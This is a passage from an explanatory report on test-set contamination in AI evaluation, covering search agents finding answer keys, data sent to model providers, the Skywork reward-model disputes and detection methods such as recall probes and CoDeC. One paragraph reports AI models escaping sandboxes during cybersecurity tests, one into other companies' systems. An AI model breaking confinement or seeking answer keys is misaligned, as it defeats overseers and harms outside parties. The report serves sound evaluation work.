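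The middle case needs some judgment. Reading a general guideline on warfarin is part of a grader's job, and the grader can do the same for new questions. But it may not find a doctor's reply to each new question.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on three benchmarks, including GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on the hosting site Hugging Face. Blocking that site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. These two figures imply an effect of less than half a point on the overall score.

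The share could be much higher for a set with many copies. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, entering the first 150 characters of each, and read the top five result snippets. For 13.8% of the questions, the snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This is better evidence of what an agent could find than of exposure in training, which is how they interpret it. Some of the hits are probably older than the benchmark, because MMLU took questions from practice exams that were already online. They assumed rather than measured the effect on scores, multiplying the models' accuracy by the flagged share and then by a fixed 0.4 to get about four points.

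A system may find a test's answers in one run and not in another, so the test's publisher can't rule this out in advance. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore want each reported score to come with a record of what the system could access and what it retrieved. They had two outside coders read 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none of these documents addressed every type of contamination in their scheme. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, so the more detailed counts are rough.

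Angulo and colleagues don't count telling a system not to look for answers as a control, since the instruction works only if the system obeys it. They recommend cutting off the network and reading the transcripts. Isolation can also fail. Tom Chivers reported in Semafor in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had left its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. In July, OpenAI models in another cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether those models reached an answer key.

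If a grader searches the web in daily use, testing it offline measures a different grader. The company can instead leave the search tool on, block the sites known to host the set, and read the log for each item. If the grader opened a page containing the item, the company should drop that item from the score. These steps wouldn't be necessary for a set that has never been online.

### Items sent to another company's model

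A company that uses a hosted model as a grader sends the model's provider the prompt and response for each item in the set, along with any criteria the grader needs. The provider doesn't need the physician's label, because the company can compare the grader's verdicts with the labels on its own machines. The provider receives labels only if someone includes them in the instructions as worked examples, or asks the model to explain why it disagreed with the physician.

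The provider's terms determine what happens to the rest. The company should find out whether the provider may train on its inputs, how long it keeps them, and who can read them. These terms often differ between products from the same provider. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from consumer accounts unless users opted out, and would keep those conversations for up to five years. The change didn't apply to its commercial services. An employee who pastes ten items into a personal account to see how the model responds can therefore put those items under different terms from the ones the company negotiated.

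Even if a provider promises not to train on the data it receives, it keeps a copy on its servers until the retention period ends. Providers may keep material longer if an automatic check flags it as dangerous, which could easily happen to questions about overdoses. Services between the company and the provider, such as tools that log prompts for debugging, keep copies under their own terms. Zero-retention agreements reduce these risks, and running an open model locally avoids them.

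There seems to be no public case of a provider training on test items in breach of its terms, though an outsider would be unlikely to discover one. The risk matters most when the provider's next model is also the company's next grader or policy model, because a leak would then affect the system the company wants to test.

### The case for publishing

Outsiders can find wrong labels only if they can see them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck a large sample of MMLU, which had been a standard test for years, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. Physicians make mistakes too. If 10 of the company's 200 labels are wrong, a grader that is right 80% of the time will on average agree with only 77% of the labels (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%). If the set is private, that error affects every measurement until someone inside the company notices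 the wrong labels.

Publication also makes graders easier to compare. Suppose two graders are each right about 80% of the time. If their developers test them on separate private sets of 200 answers, the difference between the scores has a standard error of four percentage points, even if the two sets are equally hard. If the developers use the same 200 answers, and the graders are both right or both wrong on 92% of them, the standard error falls to two points. Separate sets would each need four times as many labels to match that precision.

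Other researchers can also check the conclusions a team draws from its data. Qin and colleagues published results for every benchmark, so readers can see that ERNIE keeps part of its lead.

None of these benefits requires publishing before the final test. If a company freezes its grader in March and releases the labels in June, the grader can't learn from them unless it searches the web, so its measured agreement remains valid. Publication does spoil the set for testing later systems, so the company will need a new set of labels. A company that already plans to replace its set every year loses little by releasing the old one, provided the new one doesn't reuse its questions or criteria.

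A company that can't afford a new set could publish a random 50 of the 200 items and keep the rest. If outside physicians find four wrong labels among the 50, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 3% and 19%. That is enough to show whether the labeling needs to be reviewed, but the company's own experts would still have to find the errors in the other 150.

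## Checking whether a grader has seen its test labels

Once copies of a test set are circulating, a company that wants to use the set has to find out whether its grader has trained on one. If the grader's training data is public, anyone can search it. If it isn't, outsiders can only change the test items and see how the grader's scores change. Skywork AI, which made the reward models with the gold and silver sets, provides an example of both situations.

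### Open data: Skywork and RewardBench

RewardBench is a public test of reward models with 2,985 preference pairs. In October 2024, Skywork's first reward models held first and seventh place on its leaderboard. Skywork had published the models' training data, about 82,000 preference pairs, so Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, could compare it with the test set. The script he published with *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* compares prompts and ignores responses. It flags any training prompt that shares a run of 7 to 13 words with a test prompt, and ranks the matches by the number of shared runs.

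A shared run of 13 words always contains shared runs of seven, so counting the longer runs flags no extra matches, but it does rank long matches higher. An unbroken shared passage of L words (with L at least 12) scores (L − 6) + (L − 7) + … + (L − 12), or 7L − 63. The three matches that Lambert prints scored 2,128, 350 and 294, which fits shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, long enough that they are plainly copies.

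Some of the weaker matches may not be real matches. The script's word counter skips one-character words by default, so two mathematics problems that differ only in their single-digit numbers count as a match. Of the 673 RewardBench prompts that had a match, 233 were mathematics problems. Another 297 were programming exercises in six languages, with 44 to 53 in each, so they are probably the same fifty or so exercises counted once per language.

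Lambert traced the overlap to a synthetic dataset called Magpie Ultra. To make a Magpie dataset, researchers give a chat model an empty conversation and let it write both the user's question and the answer. Magpie Ultra used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert writes that he would never have expected such a dataset to be contaminated, and thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts. He also notes that some of RewardBench's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so the test and the Skywork data may both come from an older collection.

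The script had flagged 5,402 training prompts. For version 0.2 of the data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Skywork-Reward*) removed the 4,957 flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, about 6% of the data, which left 445 flagged prompts from other sources. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by much less, from 673 to 460, because one remaining training prompt can match several test prompts.

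They then retrained both models on the smaller dataset. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench and its harder 2025 successor, RewardBench 2.

| Model | RewardBench, before removal | RewardBench, after | RewardBench 2, before removal | RewardBench 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

Liu and colleagues see the higher RewardBench scores as a reason to doubt that the overlap helped, since real contamination should have made the earlier scores higher. They also retrained without any matched pairs, and the scores barely changed. Their doubt is plausible because only prompts had leaked. Llama wrote new responses to those prompts and another reward model ranked them, so the Magpie pairs did not include RewardBench's labels.

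But the overall scores could not have revealed much. The removal left 213 test prompts, 7% of the benchmark, without a match. If the overlap had raised accuracy on those prompts from 90% to 100%, the overall score would have risen by about 0.7 points, and retraining a model can easily cause a change of that size. The 27B model gained 2.0 points in reasoning and lost 1.5 on the difficult chat items, which gives an idea of the noise. Scoring the 213 prompts separately, before and after the removal, would be a more sensitive test.

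The gaps on RewardBench 2 are even harder to interpret. A rough calculation from the sizes of its six parts gives a single model's score a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two versions of a model tend to miss the same items, with an error correlation of 0.75, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Neither the 0.5-point drop nor the 1.4-point drop is clearly more than chance.

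RewardBench 2 didn't exist when Skywork assembled the data, so even a real drop on it would not be evidence of a leak. It would more likely mean that the 4,957 pairs had been useful for training. A leak would cause a larger drop on RewardBench than on RewardBench 2. Both models showed the reverse, so there is no sign that the overlap inflated their RewardBench scores, though noise could hide an effect of about a point.

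### Closed data: an instruction removed from JudgeBench

Zhilin Wang (2025), who has built competing reward models, questioned the results of Skywork's second series, V2, in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. He was suspicious because the best V2 model had improved on earlier reward models by wide margins on seven benchmarks that don't correlate well with one another. Skywork had not released V2's training data at the time.

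One of the seven was *JudgeBench*, which consists of pairs of answers to hard questions, one right and one wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that even GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it. The benchmark's knowledge section has 154 items built from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, so a response that picks K ends in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The chosen letter still appeared earlier in each response, so he reasoned that a reward model would keep its score unless it had overfitted to the format.

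The table converts his percentages into numbers of items. Guessing would get 77 of the 154 right, and the last column shows how much of each model's lead over guessing disappeared.

| Model | Right, original | Right, edited | Items lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M version | 124 (80.5%) | 103 (66.9%) | 21 | 45% |
| V2 Llama 8B | 115 (74.7%) | 108 (70.1%) | 7 | 18% |
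| V2 Qwen3 8B | 107 (69.5%) | 98 (63.6%) | 9 | 30% |
| 2024 Llama 8B, data version 0.2 | 92 (59.7%) | 83 (53.9%) | 9 | 60% |
| 2024 Llama 8B, data version 0.1 | about 90 (58.5%) | about 82 (53.0%) | about 8 | about 60% |

All five models lost items. Skywork released version 0.1 of its data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, so the model trained on it can't have learned JudgeBench's labels from that data. Its loss of about eight items suggests that the edit itself makes the task harder. These reward models compute their score at the last token of the response, right after the repeated letters, so without those letters the model has to find the answer further back.

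The 40M version lost far more items than the others, but it started further above guessing, and the two 2024 models lost a larger share of their lead. The ordinary V2 Llama model is therefore the useful comparison, because it has the same base model and trained on the same 26 million pairs. The 40M version also trained on pairs drawn from 14 million that Skywork had originally discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

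The 40M version lost 14 more items than this sibling. How surprising that is depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which Wang doesn't report. If each model got five items right that it had previously got wrong, the 40M version's verdicts changed on 31 items and its sibling's on 17. The difference of 14 then has a standard error of √(31 + 17), or about seven items. The excess is therefore about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not enough to prove an accusation of leakage.

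If the excess is real, one explanation is that the model was trained on the test labels. Another is that the extra pairs included many multiple-choice answers that ended in a repeated letter, so the model may have learned to look for the answer there without ever seeing a JudgeBench item. A third is that the model learned to reward responses that follow the instruction, which would help if the wrong answers broke the format more often. This seems less likely, because the two siblings score almost the same on a separate test of instruction following (67.8% and 66.2%).

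To distinguish memory from habit, researchers could write new multiple-choice questions with the same instruction as a control, collect right and wrong answers, and make the same edit. If the 40M version's score fell as much on these questions as on JudgeBench, the cause would be a habit. If its score fell much more on JudgeBench, it had probably trained on those items.

Wang also points to the gap between the Llama and Qwen models, which he describes as trained on the same data. Two of his three figures, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match the 40M version of the Llama model, which was trained on extra data. The paper's scores for the ordinary V2 Llama model give gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points. Gaps that large could still come from test material in Llama's own training, as he suggests, or from Llama being a better starting point for a grader.

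Wang calls his test "certainly not a perfect design" and says the 40M version "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data. He limits the finding to the format of JudgeBench's knowledge section and doesn't claim that the model had memorized the underlying questions.

### Skywork's filter and later evidence

Skywork seems not to have replied publicly to Wang's post. In the V2 paper, Liu and colleagues state that they used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any of the evaluation benchmarks.

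This matters for the JudgeBench result because the instruction to repeat the letter is more than 20 words long, so a working 13-word filter would flag every training prompt that contained it, whatever the question. The habit could still have come from prompts that worded the instruction differently, since the filter didn't check responses. It could also have come from flagged pairs that Skywork kept. Liu and colleagues classed about 23% of the flagged samples as false positives after manual inspection, and a reviewer might dismiss a match on a stock instruction if the questions differed.

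The March 2026 version of the paper adds a stricter check that matches runs of 5 to 13 words across whole items, including both responses, and has a language model review the matches. Liu and colleagues report that none of the additional matches was real contamination. This check is better evidence than the original filter because it includes the responses. But the result is Skywork's own account, and word matching can still miss reworded items or, as Wang mentions, multiple-choice questions with shuffled options.

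The revised paper also addresses Wang's complaint that nobody had shown the V2 models to be useful for training. A policy model trained with the ordinary V2 Llama model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with Skywork's 27B model from 2024. This makes it unlikely that the ordinary model's scores come mostly from memorized labels. The experiment didn't include the 40M version, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of that model.

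A test on new material gave a less favorable result. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on new responses from 20 language models to rewritten prompts from six benchmarks. For each pair of reward models, it selected the ten response pairs on which they disagreed most and used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide which model was right. The ordinary V2 Llama model came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork's 27B model from 2024, trained on the data with the RewardBench overlap, came first with 91.6%.

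Luo and colleagues kept only strong disagreements between models, so their figures are close to win rates, and they average 50% across the ten models. The V2 model's 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong three quarters of the time. A reward model trained differently from the others could score badly on these disagreements and still be right about most ordinary pairs. The V2 model also ranked below a much smaller model from 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its usefulness in training and suggests that the method favors some models for reasons other than accuracy. The result is a reason to test the V2 models on fresh human labels, but it can't show whether they were exposed to a benchmark, because a model can generalize badly without any leak.

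### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* (2025) partly to avoid reusing prompts that were already in circulation. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked the prompts against 20 widely used benchmarks and found no overlap. On most items, a reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of the 50% it would get with two responses. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

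Most of the 20-point drop could come from the change of format rather than from leakage that had inflated the old scores. Suppose a grader picks the better of two responses 90% of the time. To get a RewardBench 2 item right, it has to prefer the correct response to three wrong ones. If its errors on the three comparisons were unrelated, it would succeed 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. But the errors are related, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response, and a simple model in which the scores of right and wrong responses follow normal curves gives 78%. So a grader with no exposure to the old test could lose 12 to 17 points from the extra responses alone.

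The subject matter changed too. A new section on precise instruction following requires responses to obey a rule such as avoiding the letter "u", and most of the leading models scored below 50% on it. The mathematics section is also hard. Scores often did not drop on the sections that most resemble the old ones. For example, Skywork's retrained 27B model scored 93.0 on safety in the old benchmark and 96.9 in the new one. It scored 89.9 on the old difficult chat items and 91.7 on the section that replaced them.

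If leakage were the main cause, models with more exposure to RewardBench should have fallen further. GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't build to compete on reward benchmarks, fell by 21.8 points, compared with 19.0 for Skywork's 27B model. The 40M version, which Wang suspected, fell by only 11.3, to 86.5. Skywork released that model about a month after RewardBench 2 became public, so the benchmark's items had little time to spread into other datasets. That counts somewhat in Skywork's favor, although the company could have used the benchmark to choose between versions.

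Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of the benchmark were less correlated among other developers' models than among the models they trained for the study. They suggest that the field had partly optimized for version 1, which could happen through adaptive reuse, without any training on the items. But the outside models were mostly top performers with similar scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation by itself.

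RewardBench 2 was meant to be a better benchmark. Estimating the leak would instead have required new prompts with the same format, mix of subjects and labeling procedure as the old benchmark. RewardBench 2 was also published in full, so its prompts are reliably new only to graders trained before June 2025.

### Testing a grader of one's own

Unlike Wang, a company checking its own grader can often search the training data, and it can ask its physicians to label new answers. The new answers serve as a control group, because any change that makes the old items harder for the grader should make the new ones harder too. The tests below start with the one that takes the least work.

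1. Search the grader's training data for the prompts, responses and verdicts. If a verdict turns up with its answer, the item has leaked and the company should drop it. If only a prompt turns up, as in the Skywork case, it should compare agreement on the matched items with agreement on the rest. Finding nothing rules out only the kinds of copy that the search can detect.

2. Hide the response. The company replaces each answer with a blank and has the grader give a verdict on the question alone. If physicians accept 30% of the answers, a grader that rejects everything is right 70% of the time, so that is the score to beat. On 200 items, 77% or more would be hard to put down to chance. It could still be innocent, because the policy model may answer certain kinds of question badly, which makes the verdict partly predictable. In that case the grader will do about as well on the new questions.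 If it beats the baseline only on the old ones, it has probably stored the verdicts.

3. Change the answer so that the correct verdict flips. For instance, a physician takes an acceptable answer that warns against combining warfarin with ibuprofen, and edits it to say that a few days of ibuprofen are fine. A grader that evaluates the answer should now reject it, while one that recognizes the item may repeat the old verdict. Graders also miss such edits through plain inaccuracy, as GPT-4o-mini did when it kept giving credit for content that researchers had deleted. So the result points to a leak only if the grader misses more of the edits on old items than on new ones.

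4. Paraphrase the question and the answer, and have a physician confirm that the verdict still applies. If agreement falls much further on the old items than on the new ones, the grader was relying on their exact wording. If it falls equally on both, the grader is sensitive to wording in general, which is a defect but not a leak. If it doesn't fall at all, the company can't conclude that the set is clean, because a grader trained on reworded copies would also pass.

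5. Compare agreement on the old items with agreement on the new ones, without altering either. The same version of the policy model should write the new answers, and the physicians should label them with some of the old answers mixed in, so that the company can see whether their standards have shifted. This is the only one of the tests that estimates how many points of agreement the leak has added. A gap can also mean that the new questions happened to be harder.

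To use the fifth test on a pairwise reward model, the company needs new pairs of responses. The second test needs more adjustment because hiding both responses leaves the model nothing to compare, so the company can hide the prompt instead. If the model still picks the preferred response, it may have memorized it, or it may only be favoring the longer or better formatted one. New pairs also help distinguish these two explanations.

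These comparisons have limited statistical power with only a few hundred labels. With 200 old and 200 new items and agreement near 80%, the gap in the fifth test has a standard error of four points. The test would usually miss the six-point inflation in the opening example, where 60 of the 200 items had leaked. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five takes about 700 items in each group. The paraphrase test is more precise with the same labels because it compares each item with its own reworded version. If rewording changes whether the grader agrees with the physicians on 20 of the 200 items in each group, the difference between the drop in agreement on old items and the drop on new items has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

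The pattern of results can also show how the set leaked. Suppose the grader can't predict verdicts with the response hidden, and handles flipped and paraphrased answers equally well on old and new items, but agrees with the physicians much less often on the new ones. It probably hasn't memorized anything. More likely, developers revised its instructions until they fitted the old items, which leaves no trace in the training data. The query log would list the versions they had scored.

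## Checking whether a policy model has seen the set

A policy model produces no verdicts to compare with the physicians', so the company has to look for signs of exposure in the text it generates and the probabilities it assigns to text. The available tests depend on how much access the tester has, and the table lists them from least access to most.

| What the tester can use | Test | Sign of exposure |
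|---|---|---|
| The model's written output | Recall probe | The output contains details of an item that the model couldn't have inferred |
| Written output, plus new questions | Fresh replica | The model does better on the old questions than on matched new ones |
| Probabilities of the tokens the model writes | Self-Critique | The model's second solution follows the same pattern as its first |
| Probabilities of any text the tester chooses | Min-K%, reference models, item order, CoDeC | The items, or their order, are more probable than they should be |
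| Training data | Search | The data contain the item |

Unlike most benchmarks, a trusted set contains answers that the policy model or an earlier version of it wrote. The model may therefore reproduce those answers or give them a high probability without having trained on them. The company should instead test whether the model has seen the patients' questions and the physicians' criteria, which people wrote.

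### Recall probes on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

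One early sign that GPT-5.2 might have seen the tasks was that it solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Engineers had rechecked 138 tasks that an older model, o3, didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In some, the hidden tests require a specific function name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. One task in Django, a web framework, had tests that required the parameter "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and placed its introduction around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which is accurate because Django added it in 4.1.

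OpenAI then probed three models for recall: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

1. GPT-5 acted as the prober. It received each task's ID, description, official fix and tests.
2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its prompts and strategy in response to earlier replies. It could also write the opening words of the target's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model labeled how much new, task-specific information the target had produced, and rated the evidence of exposure from "none" to "strong".
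4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.
5. OpenAI manually reviewed the strong cases that it published.

Without step 4, the results would mean little, because a prober that knows the answer can leak it over 15 turns of hints.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Gemini received only the task ID and wrote out the corrected pattern for valid usernames with the right line numbers. Claude named the file and method that one fix had changed and quoted the deleted lines, including a comment, word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from a bug report and produced the condition that the fix had added, including a password check that the excerpt didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although the surrounding lines in the model's version differ from the original.

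These examples are good evidence that each model had seen some of the answers. They don't show how much exposure raised any model's score, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced a strong case. Some of the answers could also have come from public code instead of the benchmark. Claude's deleted lines were in the project's public code before the fix, and GPT-5.2's condition has been in Django's code since the fix. The source makes no difference to a coding score, but someone tracing a leak would need to know it.

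OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model produced a complete official fix. This is a useful control because it shows that the probe doesn't turn up strong evidence of contamination on every benchmark.

A company testing its medical set should also probe the model with new questions it can't have seen. Suppose the model completes six of the 200 old questions word for word and none of 200 new ones. If exposure made no difference, all six completions would come from the old questions only about 1.5% of the time. As with the decontamination judge, both the prober and the target model should run on the company's own machines.

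Reddy M and Karmakar ran a recall probe without a control set of new questions. They hid a wrong answer option, or one word of the question, in 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to fill in the gap. On average, Reddy M and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized. But they compared the models only with random guessing, and a reader can often guess a missing word from its sentence or a wrong option from the other options. The models reproduced the exact wording of the hidden option 14.2% of the time. That figure is harder to explain by guessing, but it also needs a comparison with new questions.

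### Truncated questions and random rewards

A simpler probe is to show the model the beginning of a question and let it continue. There is no prober, so nothing can give the answer away. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows how often each model completed a mathematics problem word for word after seeing the first 60%.

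| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests were released after Qwen2.5, so they serve as controls. Qwen's recall fell to zero on both, which rules out its just being good at guessing how mathematics problems end. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench.

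The problem text has to be cut early enough that the rest is hard to guess. When Qwen and Llama saw 80% of each problem, both completed 5% of LiveMathBench, because the last few words of a problem are often predictable. With only 40% of the text, Qwen still completed 39.2% of MATH-500, while Llama completed 0.6%.

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why several reinforcement learning studies had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the reward for each answer was random. Random rewards should teach a model nothing, and Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

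Formatting is part of the explanation. The experiments put each question in a chat format that the base Qwen model hadn't learned, which lowered its starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without that format, and that most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it got without the format.

They trace the rest to the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several answers to a question, then raises the probability of tokens in the better-rewarded answers and lowers it in the others. To keep each update small, the algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move, typically to between 80% and 120% of its old value. With random rewards, the average effect is to push a token's probability back when it moves outside these limits. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed back from either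 side. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. It can only be pushed up, so on average it becomes more likely.

Random rewards therefore make a model's most likely wording even more likely. If the model has memorized the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, it will then give that answer more often.

To test this on problems that Qwen couldn't have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. For both five-step and ten-step calculations, they trained on 700 problems and kept 300 for validation. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

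The recall probe is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 was trained on MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that exposure caused the gains from random rewards, because long calculations differ from competition problems in many ways. In the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, which is too low for random rewards to have this effect. A model can also be confident because it is good at a problem, even if it has never seen it, so random rewards might help on new competition problems that Qwen finds easy. Wu and colleagues would need to test such problems to support their claim that the results rule out mathematical skill as the explanation.

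Whichever explanation is right, a developer can mistake a useless training method for an effective one if the only test is a set that the model has seen.

### Likelihood tests

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a tester who can read token probabilities can look for text with unusually high probability. Min-K%, a common version of this test, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely K% of tokens. For a 40-token question with K set to 20, the score is the average over the eight least likely tokens. The method relies on the assumption that text the model was trained on contains few tokens with very low probability.

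That assumption often fails. "Can he take ibuprofen for a few days?" is an ordinary sentence that any model would find fairly predictable, while a question about a rare drug with a misspelled name may stay surprising even after training. A reference model helps to separate exposure from predictability:

score = log-probability under the tested model − log-probability under the reference model

This version of the check assumes that the two models differ mainly in whether they were trained on the item. The company could use the previous version of its policy model as the reference if it trained that model before the trusted set existed. Even then, a new model trained on more medical text will assign higher probability to medical questions in general.

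Researchers usually report how well such a test works as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. If three seen items score 9, 7 and 4 and two unseen items score 6 and 2, the seen item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

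A test with a high AUROC can still miss many of the seen items. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow normal curves of equal width and the false-alarm rate is set at 5%, a test with an AUROC of 89% finds about 54% of the seen items. At an AUROC of 80% it finds about a third, and at 70% about 18%.

### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) instead tests the file as a whole, using the order of its items. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so, because it may have learned which item follows which.

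The basic test computes the probability the model assigns to the whole set in its published order and in many random orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/100. To make the test more sensitive, Oren and colleagues split the file into blocks of neighboring items, compare each block's published order with the average of its shuffled orders, and test whether the differences are above zero overall.

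The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely when someone made the file. If so, the test has a known false alarm rate, which Min-K% lacks. But many files break this assumption, for instance by numbering their items or grouping them by topic. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files break it. A company can satisfy the assumption for its own set by shuffling the items once before saving them.

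They checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, whose training data they had seeded with ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies of a set.

When Oren and colleagues applied the test to public models, the clearest result was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, with a p-value of 0.001. They treat this result as borderline because they ran 28 such tests on four general models, not counting MMLU, and chance alone would produce a p-value that low in at least one of them about 3% of the time.

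For the company's 200 questions, the test is probably too weak unless a model has trained on many copies of the file. It also suits pretraining better than later stages, because fine-tuning usually presents each example separately and the model can't learn their order. When a model does write out a benchmark in sequence, as ERNIE did with HumanEval, the recall probe has already shown that the model saw it.

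### CoDeC

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) also tests a whole set but doesn't depend on its order. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes four steps.

1. Measure the average log-probability of an item's tokens.
2. Put another item from the same set in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the extra item raised or lowered the model's confidence.
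4. Repeat for every item. The score is the share of items for which confidence fell.

If a set is new to the model, an example from it shows the model what the items look like, so the model's confidence usually rises. If the model has trained on the set, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized. Most unseen sets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, particularly if their items are so varied that seeing one doesn't help with the next. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score as a warning if it is above 80% or far above other models' scores on the same set. They report stable results with as few as 100 items, so a set of 200 is large enough.

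CoDeC separated known training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three likelihood methods. Much of the training data came from large pretraining collections, while the unseen data came from recent benchmarks, news and websites, so differences in the kind of text may have made them easier to separate. In a fine-tuning experiment, which is more relevant to a leaked test set, every model scored above 90% on the dataset it had been trained on.

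Zawalski and colleagues say that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove the set was in the training data. In the same experiments, a model that had trained on some MMLU questions also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. If a company has trained its policy model on thousands of patients' questions from the same clinic as the trusted set, CoDeC may give a high score even if none of the set's 200 items leaked.

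NVIDIA used CoDeC as an additional guide when choosing which benchmarks to search for in the training data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on training small models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations, reports CoDeC scores from 21% to 78% on the arithmetic test GSM8K and from 26% to 71% on MATH.

That paper also built GSM8K+, which keeps the original word problems but gives the arithmetic symbols new meanings. For example, "+" might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so that 3 + 4 is 5. A model that repeats a stored answer will be wrong. The CoDeC score on this version was 0%. But every prompt now includes unfamiliar definitions in the same layout, and one example makes such text easier to predict. The score therefore doesn't rule out that the models had memorized the original word problems.

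Qwen3-4B calculated the redefined answer correctly in its graph 44% of the time but almost never gave it as its final answer. It gave the answer to the original problem 42% of the time. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* attributes this to memory. The model could also have ignored the new definitions and done ordinary arithmetic, which gives the same number. Changing the people and quantities in each problem would help distinguish these explanations.

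### Exposure followed by more training

Policy models usually go through several stages of training, and a later stage can weaken the signs of an earlier leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, using six mathematics and science benchmarks. They fine-tuned a model on half of each benchmark's questions, with answers from a stronger model, and held out the other half. Then they compared ten detection methods before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the AUROC of the best detector, which uses a reference model.

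| Training | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | |
| Fine-tuning with benchmark questions | 47.2% | 89% |
| The same, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 80% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with benchmark questions | 45.0% | 75% |

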